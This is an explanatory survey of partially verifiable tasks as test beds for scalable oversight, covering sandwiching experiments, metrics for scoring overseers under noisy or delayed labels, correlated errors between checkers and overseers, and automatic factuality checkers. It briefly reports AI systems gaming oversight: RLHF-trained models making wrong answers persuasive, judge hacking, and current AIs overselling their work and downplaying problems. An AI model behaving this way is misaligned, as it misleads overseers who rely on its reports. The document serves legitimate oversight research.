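# Partially verifiable tasks as test beds for scalable oversight

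## What partially verifiable tasks are and why oversight research needs them

Scalable oversight is an area of AI safety research on how to judge and train AI systems on tasks their overseers cannot reliably evaluate unaided. A model asked to write a large program or survey a scientific literature may make errors that a competent reader would miss, and the problem grows as models become more able than the people checking them. Partially verifiable tasks have a true answer, but establishing it is expensive, slow or error-prone, or the available check covers only part of the work. Examples include checking the facts in a long biography, predicting the winner of a future election and judging whether a published experiment is sound. Researchers can test oversight methods on such tasks because they are hard to judge on the spot, but at least some of the judge's decisions can eventually be checked.

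The policy is the model whose output is being judged. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The overseer, or judge, is the person or model that evaluates the output, with or without AI assistance. The capability gap is how much better the policy is at the task than the overseer. If there is no gap, the overseer can redo the work and compare, but if the gap is wide, it has to rely on how the work looks or on whatever the policy offers in support.

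How good an output looks to a person is a poor basis for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the model being trained (the policy) so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) separates three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and what the reward model predicts. Training directly optimizes only the prediction. All three can rise together while raters can tell good work from work that only looks good. When raters cannot, the policy can score higher by making wrong answers persuasive, and the ratings will not show the difference.

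Wen and colleagues looked for this effect on questions about long stories and on programming problems, for which they had the correct answers. After RLHF, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Evaluators had three minutes per answer on the story questions. The share of wrong answers they accepted there rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

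Those numbers are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that in the story task the reward model never received the story. The policy received so little of it that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. After they fixed this and moved to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one setup they reran, and the reward hacking (a rising score without better work) disappeared. The original team had defended the reward model's limited information as realistic. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human trials, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, so it is still unclear how strongly ordinary RLHF leads models to act on that incentive. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*,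 Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with an AI judge in place of people. The judge came to accept more of their answers, with almost no gain in accuracy. Each of these studies needed an answer key, because without one the rise in approval would have looked like progress.

### The experimental dilemma

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023) wanted test tasks that come from the real world, that people cannot evaluate directly, and that have ground truth, meaning an answer researchers can use to score the overseer's judgement. Oversight is awkward to study because tasks that meet the first two conditions tend to fail the third.

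Formal proof in mathematics is a fully checkable task, because the check is easy, immediate and almost without error. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, had written the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Few people could follow the proof, but anyone who reads the statement of the theorem and runs the checker knows whether the proof holds. An elaborate method for helping people judge it would therefore add very little.

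Assessing a research agenda is a purely judged task because evaluators' opinions are the only check available soon enough to be useful. An AI assistant might well change a reviewer's mind about which of two five-year research plans deserves funding, but nobody could tell whether the change was for the better. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, attributes this difficulty to how the field is defined, since the tasks that call for scalable oversight are the ones people struggle to evaluate, which makes it hard for them to verify that a method works.

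### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a partial solution, called sandwiching, in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experimental programme. Researchers pick a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model using any technique they like, but without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result.

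Medical advice is the usual example. People with no medical training, who may not ask a doctor or open a textbook, try to get a language model to give only sound advice, even though the model has learned from both the research literature and a great deal of nonsense. Medical experts score the advice, and in an outer loop the researchers use those scores to improve the technique and start again. The researchers want a technique that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, because only such a technique would be useful where no expert can score the result.

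The first trial was deliberately simple. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering multiple-choice questions, with five minutes for each question. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level, or QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of some 5,000 words. On MMLU, participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant. The model alone scored 65.6% using the best method, and the published estimate for experts was 90%. On QuALITY, participants scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant, the model alone scored 66.9%, and readers without a time limit scored 93.5%.

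This is better evidence that such experiments are feasible than that chatting with a model is a sound form of oversight, and Bowman and colleagues interpret it the same way. They had only four participants per task because they dropped the strongest of each five, who had outscored the model, and the design requires participants who are less capable than the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which removes much of what makes real oversight hard, deciding when to trust a method. Even with this feedback, on the MMLU questions where the participants' pooled vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time.

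The larger limitation is that sandwiching needs someone better than the model. Leike (2024) points out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that eventually there is nobody left to hire who could supply better labels. Expert labels can also be wrong. If the policy is right and the expert is wrong, the experiment counts the disagreement as the policy's error and penalises any overseer who sided with the policy. Researchers can keep using sandwiching by handicapping the non-experts, as the five-minute limit on QuALITY does, but a judge who lacks time may fail in different ways from one who lacks understanding.

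Partially verifiable tasks get their ground truth from a source other than expert judgment, such as a vote count, an archive, or a second run of an experiment. Their main advantage over sandwiching is that this ground truth remains valid however capable the policy becomes. An election result, for example, can be used to score forecasts however good the forecasters are. The advantage holds only if the result arrives and bears on what the overseer had to judge.

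### Four properties of a check

A check is any procedure that tests an output against something other than the impression it makes. Checks differ in four properties. Resource use is the money, labour or expertise a check takes. Delay is the time that must pass before anyone can run it, however much they spend. Noise is the chance that it gives the wrong verdict on what it examines. Coverage is the share of what matters in the output that it examines. A task is partially verifiable when there is a fact of the matter but at least one of these properties makes that fact seriously hard to check.

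Checks that take less effort often catch fewer kinds of error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the example of an organiser who has to approve a timetable. The organiser may not have enough attention to review every session, but can easily confirm that one person's two sessions do not overlap, which catches only that error. With a complete list of requirements, the organiser can test items at random and have a known chance of catching a timetable with a conflict, because every such timetable breaks at least one item. Very few biographies or research papers come with such a list. An answer can also pass several easy checks and still fail a complete one. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a candidate stretch of protein-coding DNA can satisfy a number of easily checked conditions and fail only on a longer scan.

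Low coverage can hide behind a check that is otherwise excellent. The evaluators whom Wen and colleagues recruited for the programming task wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, where the benchmark itself had about 34. Running a test involves almost no noise, but two or three easy ones leave most of a program's behaviour unexamined. Omissions are harder still. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations, put suspected errors before a verification panel, which confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A dose is there on the page to compare with the transcript; a missing fact counts as an error only if someone judges that it belonged in the note. (Part of the difference may come from the filter that selected the suspects.)

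Verification can be noisy even in arithmetic. Wang checked 300 answers that the AI judge had accepted and the automatic scorer had marked wrong, and found that the scorer had misread 5.7% of them. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, also warn that the parsers and solvers used to check answers in structured fields are often fragile. Verification can also be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* discusses tasks that are unsafe to verify, such as finding out whether an AI system causes harm by giving it the power to do so.

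| Task | Cost | Delay | Noise | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Negligible | None | Very low | The whole answer |
| Tested code | Low once the tests exist | Almost none | Low | Only behaviour the tests exercise |
| Biography | Moderate; each claim needs looking up | None | Moderate; sources err and conflict | Stated facts, rarely omissions or emphasis |
| Election forecast | Negligible after the count | Days to years | Low on who won, high on one forecast's quality | The outcome, not the reasoning |
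| Published experiment | High | Months to years | High; a rerun can fail by chance | The repeated result, not its interpretation |
| Research agenda | No decisive check to buy | Often decades | Expert opinion only, and experts disagree | Fragments at best |

The entries are rough, and several are debatable. The vote count reliably shows who won an election, but it is a noisy measure of a forecaster's skill, since someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance may have forecast well even if the candidate loses. The rows also can't be ranked on a single scale of verifiability. An election forecast takes less work to check than a biography but requires a much longer wait, and code with thin tests has almost no problem other than coverage. A finding about judges who learn the truth late may therefore not hold for judges who only ever learn part of it.

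A rival classification starts from information. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a ceiling on how reliably any model can do a task, R = I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output Y and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty which the prompt X removes. The shortfall splits in two:

1 − R = resolvable gap + subjective gap

More context can close the resolvable gap but not the subjective gap, where the missing information has no fixed value. Arithmetic has neither gap and is "fully verifiable". Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only the resolvable gap and are "ideally verifiable", and creative writing has the subjective gap and is "unverifiable". The scheme is useful for separating missing facts from matters of taste. It is less useful to an overseer because it classifies tasks by whether information could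 settle the answer in principle, regardless of how hard that information is to obtain. A date of birth that anyone can look up today and a laboratory result that would take a year to reproduce would both be "ideally verifiable".

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Writers on oversight also sort tasks into crisp and fuzzy, a distinction from Leike's November 2024 essay in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task crisp if it has clear criteria, its success is verifiable, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. They call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

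A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus. It is difficult to specify exactly which arrangements of pixels count as a bus, but almost anybody can tell by looking, so ordinary human labels work well for training. They are concerned only about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed, and they place much of alignment research in this class. Asking more raters helps when errors are random, but not when all the raters make the same mistake.

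A task can have clear criteria and still be hard to supervise. An election forecast has a clear criterion, but no overseer can apply it on the day of the forecast. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on measuring AI capability, therefore identifies two sources of fuzziness: the goal may be unclear, or the goal may be clear but success hard to check. Many real tasks mix the two. Whether each sentence in a biography is true is a crisp question that takes some effort to answer, while whether the biography is fair to its subject is a fuzzy one. Even work that seems crisp throughout can have fuzzy parts. Bowkis and colleagues note that an AI agent searching another model for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. In such cases the partial check usually covers the crisp part, and the rest still depends on judgement.

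That makes it risky to infer general success from success on checkable tasks. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks because tasks that are hard to grade seldom make it into a benchmark. Oversight researchers introduce the same bias when they choose tasks whose answers will eventually be known. The models may also behave differently where checks are weak. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current systems that oversell their work and play down its problems, mostly on larger tasks that are harder to check. An overseer who judges biographies, forecasts and experiments well before the answers are known has shown some ability to tell good work from work that only looks good. Experiments on partially verifiable tasks have to help settle whether that ability extends to judging a research agenda, for which there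 may never be an answer.

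## How an overseer is scored when the truth is late, costly or noisy

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI assistant helps people spot false sentences in biographies written by a model. They choose people whose lives left accessible records, have the model write the biographies, and draw 1,000 sentences from them. Every overseer works from the same fixed text and marks each sentence true or false, half the sentences with the assistant's help and half without. The researchers randomly assign which sentences come with help, because a person who has already judged a sentence alone can't judge it afresh. After the overseers finish, the researchers check the archives for all 1,000 sentences or a random sample, and compare the overseers' marks with what they find.

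Recording a judgement before the answer arrives prevents anyone from adjusting it to fit. The oversight method should also be fixed beforehand, because researchers who score ten versions of an assistant against the same answers will partly select the version that happens to suit those answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared their methods with the truth many times during development, but kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process. When the truth arrives late, as with the result of a future election, researchers cannot tune a method to it in advance.

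Looking up only the sentences that seem doubtful, or those on which overseers disagreed, measures accuracy on those sentences alone. Answers that come in early are also not a random sample.

### What to measure

Judge accuracy, the share of judgements that match the truth, is the obvious measure, but it doesn't show how much improvement was possible. Burns and colleagues introduced a ratio for this called performance gap recovered (PGR). They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on true labels to see the best it could do, which they called the strong ceiling.

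PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's accuracy and "weak-to-strong" is the accuracy of the large model that learned from it. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the poor labels did not lower its accuracy. GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged confident predictions. The same ratio can be calculated for people by replacing the three model accuracies with unassisted, assisted and expert accuracy. In the sandwiching trial on exam questions, the assistant closed 18.2 of the 32.8 points between unassisted participants and experts, or 55% of the gap.

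The ceiling is hard to measure on a partially verifiable task. Burns and colleagues needed many true labels to find it, and such a task has few. The ratio is also unstable when the gap is small, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong target. Its example is OpenTrust, a protocol in which the policy chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be more than 90% accurate without overseeing anything. The judge would also believe a policy that lied. The paper also objects to the usual baseline, consultancy, in which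 one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges may do better after a debate only because they hear both sides, whereas in consultancy they sometimes hear only the wrong one.

Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD). The policy argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another, and the measure is how much more the judge believes it when it argues for the truth:

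ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Each p is the probability the judge gives to the answer the policy has just argued for. If the judge gives 0.8 when the policy is truthful and 0.6 when it lies, the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. OpenTrust correctly gets an ASD of zero.

The team tried the measure on 100 of these problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite scores. Out of a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. A protocol can therefore score well above consultancy and still do worse than the judge alone.

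ASD also has limitations. In its logarithmic form, a judge who gives the truthful version 8% and the lying version 6% gets the same 0.29 as the judge above, despite hardly believing the truth. The measure also assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves like a model that wants to deceive, a limitation that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. An experiment can report both ASD, which estimates whether a protocol rewards honesty and so matters for training, and accuracy, which estimates whether anyone should rely on the judge's verdicts. Researchers can still use ASD when the truth arrives late, by running both arguments now and finding out afterwards which one was true.

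### When some of the labels are wrong

All of these measures compare judgements with a label, the answer that researchers treat as true. Because checks are noisy, some labels will be wrong. Let e be the share of wrong labels, and suppose for now that they fall independently of the overseer's own errors. On true-or-false questions, an overseer with true accuracy a matches the label either when both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − e), or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. Adding these gives

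measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

When 10% of labels are wrong, an overseer who is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one who is right 80% of the time scores 74%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. In general, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels, so it would halve at 25% and vanish at 50%. Even at 10%, detecting the gap with the same confidence takes about twice as many items, because the gap is smaller and each score is noisier.

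This effect does not change PGR, because the same factor multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio, though that may not hold if the ceiling model learned from the faulty labels. ASD does shrink on average by the same factor, 1 − 2e, because a wrong label swaps the two probabilities and reverses the sign for that item.

The distortion is a straight line, so researchers who know the error rates can reverse it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It allows for a checker that makes the two kinds of error at different rates. If the checker accepts correct work with probability q₁ and rejects incorrect work with probability q₀, then

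true accuracy = (measured accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

When both probabilities are 0.9, a measured 82% corrects to 90%. The two probabilities have to be estimated from a calibration set, whose items have both a trustworthy label and the checker's verdict. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where q₀ is 0.7 and q₁ is 0.9, it takes about 200 such items to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the checker.

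The correction can do harm when researchers measure the checker's error rates on one system and reuse them for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, using a third model, Mistral Large, as one of the checkers. The denominator above, q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models on these questions could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

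Comparisons between assisted and unassisted overseers carry the same risk, since assistance can change the kind of mistakes people make. If the assistant prevents obvious errors but causes subtle ones, the checker will miss more of the assisted group's errors, and the comparison will overstate how much the assistant helps. Each group therefore needs its own calibration set.

### Errors that the checker and the overseer share

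The formula for measured accuracy assumed that label errors are independent of the overseer's errors. Suppose instead that overseer A judges 80 of 100 sentences correctly, and that the labels are wrong on ten sentences, all among the 20 that A gets wrong. A matches the label on the 80 correct judgements and on ten incorrect ones, so A measures as 90% accurate. A second overseer, B, judges the ten mislabelled sentences correctly but gets ten others wrong. B is 90% accurate but measures as 80%.

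| Overseer | True accuracy | Measured, independent label errors | Measured, label errors shared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| B | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Label errors that are independent of the overseers' errors make the overseers harder to tell apart. Shared errors can reverse their ranking, and scoring more items the same way would not correct the reversal. If an overseer has true accuracy a, the labels have error rate e, and both are wrong on a share s of items, measured accuracy is a − e + 2s. For A, this can range from 70% to 90%, depending on s.

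Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how large this overlap is between AI models. They had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models' error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that happens at the rate

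p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong on 0.5% of items if their errors were independent, and on as many as 5% if one model's errors all fell within the other's. In the models' written answers, the correlation between errors was about 0.25. If the correlation between A's errors and the labels' errors were the same, both would be wrong on 5% of items. A's measured accuracy would then be exactly 80%, which is correct only because two distortions happen to cancel.

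Taking the checker from a different family of models, the usual precaution, appears to help very little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

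*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap among 71 models on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of weaker models, particularly those from the same company, and deflated the scores of stronger ones. The deflation is more worrying for oversight, because it penalises an overseer who has become more accurate than the checker. More accurate models also had more similar errors, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports as well. A better checker makes fewer mistakes, but a capable assistant is more likely to share the ones that remain.

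Some shared errors can be detected without true labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. The method misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a lower bound on shared errors. People can also share errors with machines, as when a fact-checker consults the same mistaken web page that the assistant used.

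### Spot checks and cheap labels

A more dependable remedy is to establish the truth carefully for a small random sample. The standard error, the typical distance between the sample's accuracy and the true figure, is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n is the number of items checked. With 200 items and 80% accuracy, it is about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 74% to 86%. The interval is almost the same whether the 200 items came from a thousand or a million.

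Checking 200 items from each of two groups is enough to detect a large difference in accuracy. If the groups' accuracies are 80% and 90%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the 10-point gap will usually be clear. A 5-point gap could easily be chance. Halving the standard error requires checking four times as many items, and probabilistic forecasts need even larger samples.

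Researchers can get a more precise estimate from a spot check by combining it with cheap labels for all the items. In prediction-powered inference, they take the average score that the checker producing these labels gives the overseer, then subtract the checker's average error on the spot-checked sample. Suppose the checker scores an overseer at 90% over 10,000 items. On 200 spot-checked items, it gives 91%, while the archives give 80%. The checker's score was 11 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 79%. This works even when the checker and overseer share errors, because the spot check measures the resulting bias.

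In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that cheap labels can multiply the value of true labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between the cheap scores and the true scores. If the checker is no more accurate than the model it scores, the multiplier cannot exceed two. A somewhat more accurate checker adds little. For an 80% accurate overseer and cheap labels that are 90% accurate with independent errors, 200 true labels become as useful as about 430 would be alone. If the cheap labels share their errors with the overseer, as they did with A, the equivalent is 360. In the paper's main experiments with yes-or-no scores, the multiplier passed two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

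A high rate of agreement with the truth is also poor reassurance, because a checker that agrees with the true scores 90% of the time can still be off by 10 points in either direction, as happened with A and B.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which correction to use. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it can remain valid when the calibration items are a different mix from the items under test. In Fiedler's simulations of comparisons between two models, a refined form of prediction-powered inference performed better because it uses calibration data from the particular model being evaluated. The case for prediction-powered inference seems stronger for oversight experiments, because researchers who can draw spot checks at random from the assisted and unassisted groups have no mismatch between calibration and test items to correct.

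### Labels that only rule an answer out

Sometimes nobody can supply the true answer, but several people can each rule out one possibility. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be confident that the heart is not the cause. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) call this kind of judgment a complementary label and show how to estimate accuracy from such labels.

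Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has a specialist. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer belongs to that specialist's field. A yes gives an ordinary true label and a no gives a complementary one. They then count how often the system under test avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. A correct response always avoids it. A wrong response avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. If q is the share of responses that avoid the rejected option, solving for accuracy gives

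accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

An overseer who picks one diagnosis out of four and avoids the rejected option 93.3% of the time is therefore about 80% accurate. A complementary label rules out only one option, but unlike a cheap checker's verdict, it is true. Dorner and colleagues' factor of two therefore does not apply, and enough complementary labels can replace true labels entirely. Matching the precision of one true label takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy complementary labels, where K is the number of options. That is 3.5 in this example, so 700 complementary labels are as precise as a spot check with 200 true labels. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it would take 71 complementary labels to match each true label.

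Yin and colleagues found that estimates from complementary labels can vary much more between runs than estimates from true labels. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, a small model scored 78.0% against the full answer key. Estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 77.0%, but their standard deviation across three runs was 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 points for 300 true labels. Combining the two kinds of estimate, with more weight on the more precise one, usually worked better than using either alone. On a set of medical abstracts, it cut the average standard deviation within a run from 0.96 points to 0.73.

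The researchers generated the complementary labels from existing answer keys instead of collecting them from specialists, so the experiments confirm the statistics but don't show how reliably real experts rule answers out. Experts' mistakes would matter because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. With 16 options, a one-point error becomes 15 points. The method also needs at least three possible answers that can be divided by area of expertise. Diagnoses can be divided this way, and so can software faults, since the engineers for each component can say that the bug is not theirs. The method doesn't suit a sentence in a biography, which is either true or false, because ruling out one option takes the same archival research as establishing the other.

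## Long factual answers checked against retrieved sources

Checking a thousand sentences against archives takes a lot of labour. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short model-written biographies against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. They also built an automatic checker, and most later checkers follow a similar procedure. An oversight experiment could take its labels from such a checker and verify a random sample by hand. The labels help only if the checker catches the errors that overseers are supposed to catch.

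### How the procedure works

Suppose a model's biography of an engineer called Ana Ruiz contains the sentence "She moved to Lisbon in 1962 and designed its most beautiful bridge." A typical checker handles it like this:

1. Split the sentence into single claims: she moved to Lisbon in 1962, she designed a bridge there, and the bridge is Lisbon's most beautiful.
2. Make each claim self-contained by replacing "she" with "Ana Ruiz" and "there" with "in Lisbon".
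3. Drop the claim about beauty, which no source could settle.
4. Search Wikipedia or the web for each remaining claim.
5. Have a language model read the results and label each claim supported or unsupported.
6. Combine the labels for the whole answer into a score.

Splitting an answer into individual facts is worthwhile because true and false statements often share a sentence. Min and colleagues found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

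Many checkers label a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or leave it open. Usually the results leave it open, so the label does not mean that the claim is false. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, asked people to label 320 claims using only search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3% and left the rest open.

### Precision and F1@K

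FActScore measures factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. Huang and Chen (2024) point out in *FactAlign* that a model can score very high on precision by making only the claim it is most confident in.

Length affects precision even when no one is exploiting the measure. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. When the researchers put a false detail into the first sentence, the later sentences were about as accurate as before, so early mistakes did not explain the fall. They concluded that the model runs out of the facts it recalls most reliably and then turns to less reliable ones. It could therefore raise its precision by stopping early.

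In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues added a measure of quantity as part of a checker called SAFE. Let C be the number of claims in an answer, S the number that the sources support, and K the number of supported claims expected of a full answer. Then

precision P = S/C

recall R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

with a score of 0 if S is 0. Suppose an answer makes 50 claims, the sources support 40, and K is 64. Precision is 0.8, recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and F1@64 is 1/1.425, or about 0.70. When S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(C + K), so an answer consisting of one safe claim gets 2/65, about 0.03, despite its perfect precision.

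The score depends heavily on K. The same 50-claim answer gets 0.89 if K is 32 and 0.53 if K is 100. Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of question, using the median number of claims across all the models' answers. This gave a K of 32 for one set of prompts and 11 for another. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead. Either way, a model's score depends partly on how much the other models wrote, and a short answer that fully meets the request can lose marks because other answers were unnecessarily long.

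A small change to the recall formula can make the score rise when a model adds false claims, which would be a serious flaw in a score used for training. Huang and Chen define recall with all claims, C/K, instead of supported claims, S/K, and so does *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). With K again at 64, an answer with 40 supported claims and no others scores 0.77 under both versions. If the model adds ten false claims, the original score drops to 0.70, but the altered one rises to 0.79.

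### From Wikipedia to the open web

FActScore assumes that Wikipedia clearly either supports a fact or doesn't, that every fact matters equally, and that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself. Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages meet these conditions fairly well. For each of three models, the best version of the automatic checker estimated precision, the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, to within two percentage points of the figure from human labels. But such an average can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong, because wrongly accepted facts offset wrongly rejected ones. ChatGPT judged single facts better than a smaller model did, yet it often gave a worse average because most of its mistakes were in the same direction. An experiment that scores an overseer sentence by sentence needs accurate individual labels.

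SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, running up to five searches per claim, and added the step that makes claims self-contained. It came with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers on 38 topics. Zhao and colleagues ran SAFE and FActScore on 786 facts from biographies and compared the results with the majority verdict of three people who could search the whole web. FActScore matched that verdict on 70% of facts and SAFE on 84%. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, which tries Wikipedia first and makes a single web search only if that fails, matched it on 89% at about a seventh of SAFE's cost. They noticed that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same pages, and suspect that the extra material interfered with the model's labelling.

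Song and colleagues built VeriScore, a checker that extracts only claims that a source could confirm or refute, and reads the neighbouring sentences to fill in names. SAFE, an earlier checker, had extracted "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about a single museum, and counted each one towards the score. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims in 93% of comparisons. Running VeriScore with commercial models cost $1,038 for 400 answers, so the team also trained smaller open models to do the work.

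Even so, VeriScore needs roughly 60 model calls and searches per answer. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence, then uses a small trained model to extract and label all the claims in one pass. Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster, although their average times, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, suggest about 4.5. The two systems' scores correlate at 0.80, but this close agreement doesn't show that either is accurate. One of the researchers checked 401 claims by hand and found that 8.5% of the labels were wrong, about three-quarters of them false approvals. In 29% of the answers, the model missed at least one claim.

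Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, dropped the assumption that sources agree. Their checker, FactReasoner, estimates how strongly each retrieved passage supports or contradicts a claim, then combines the estimates. If one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, the weight for the claim is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight against it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, ignoring the small chance that a passage is itself wrong. The claim's probability is then 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31 (0.32 with that chance included). In the paper's example, a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59.

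With a 70-billion-parameter model, FactReasoner reached an ordinary F1 score (without K) of 0.83 for labelling claims in biographies, measured against human labels, compared with 0.73 for FActScore's method and 0.64 for VeriScore's. Most of the gain seems to have come from testing each claim against every passage retrieved for the whole answer. Comparing the passages with one another, which should help when sources conflict, gave no measurable improvement on this dataset.

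### The checkers of 2026

Some newer checkers split sentences less. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) draws a graph of each sentence, linking the people, places and things that the sentence connects. If the graph is compact and in one piece, the checker judges the sentence whole. Otherwise it judges the connections one at a time and searches again for any it can't settle. *TriQua* (2026) still splits sentences but keeps qualifiers attached to the basic statement they modify.

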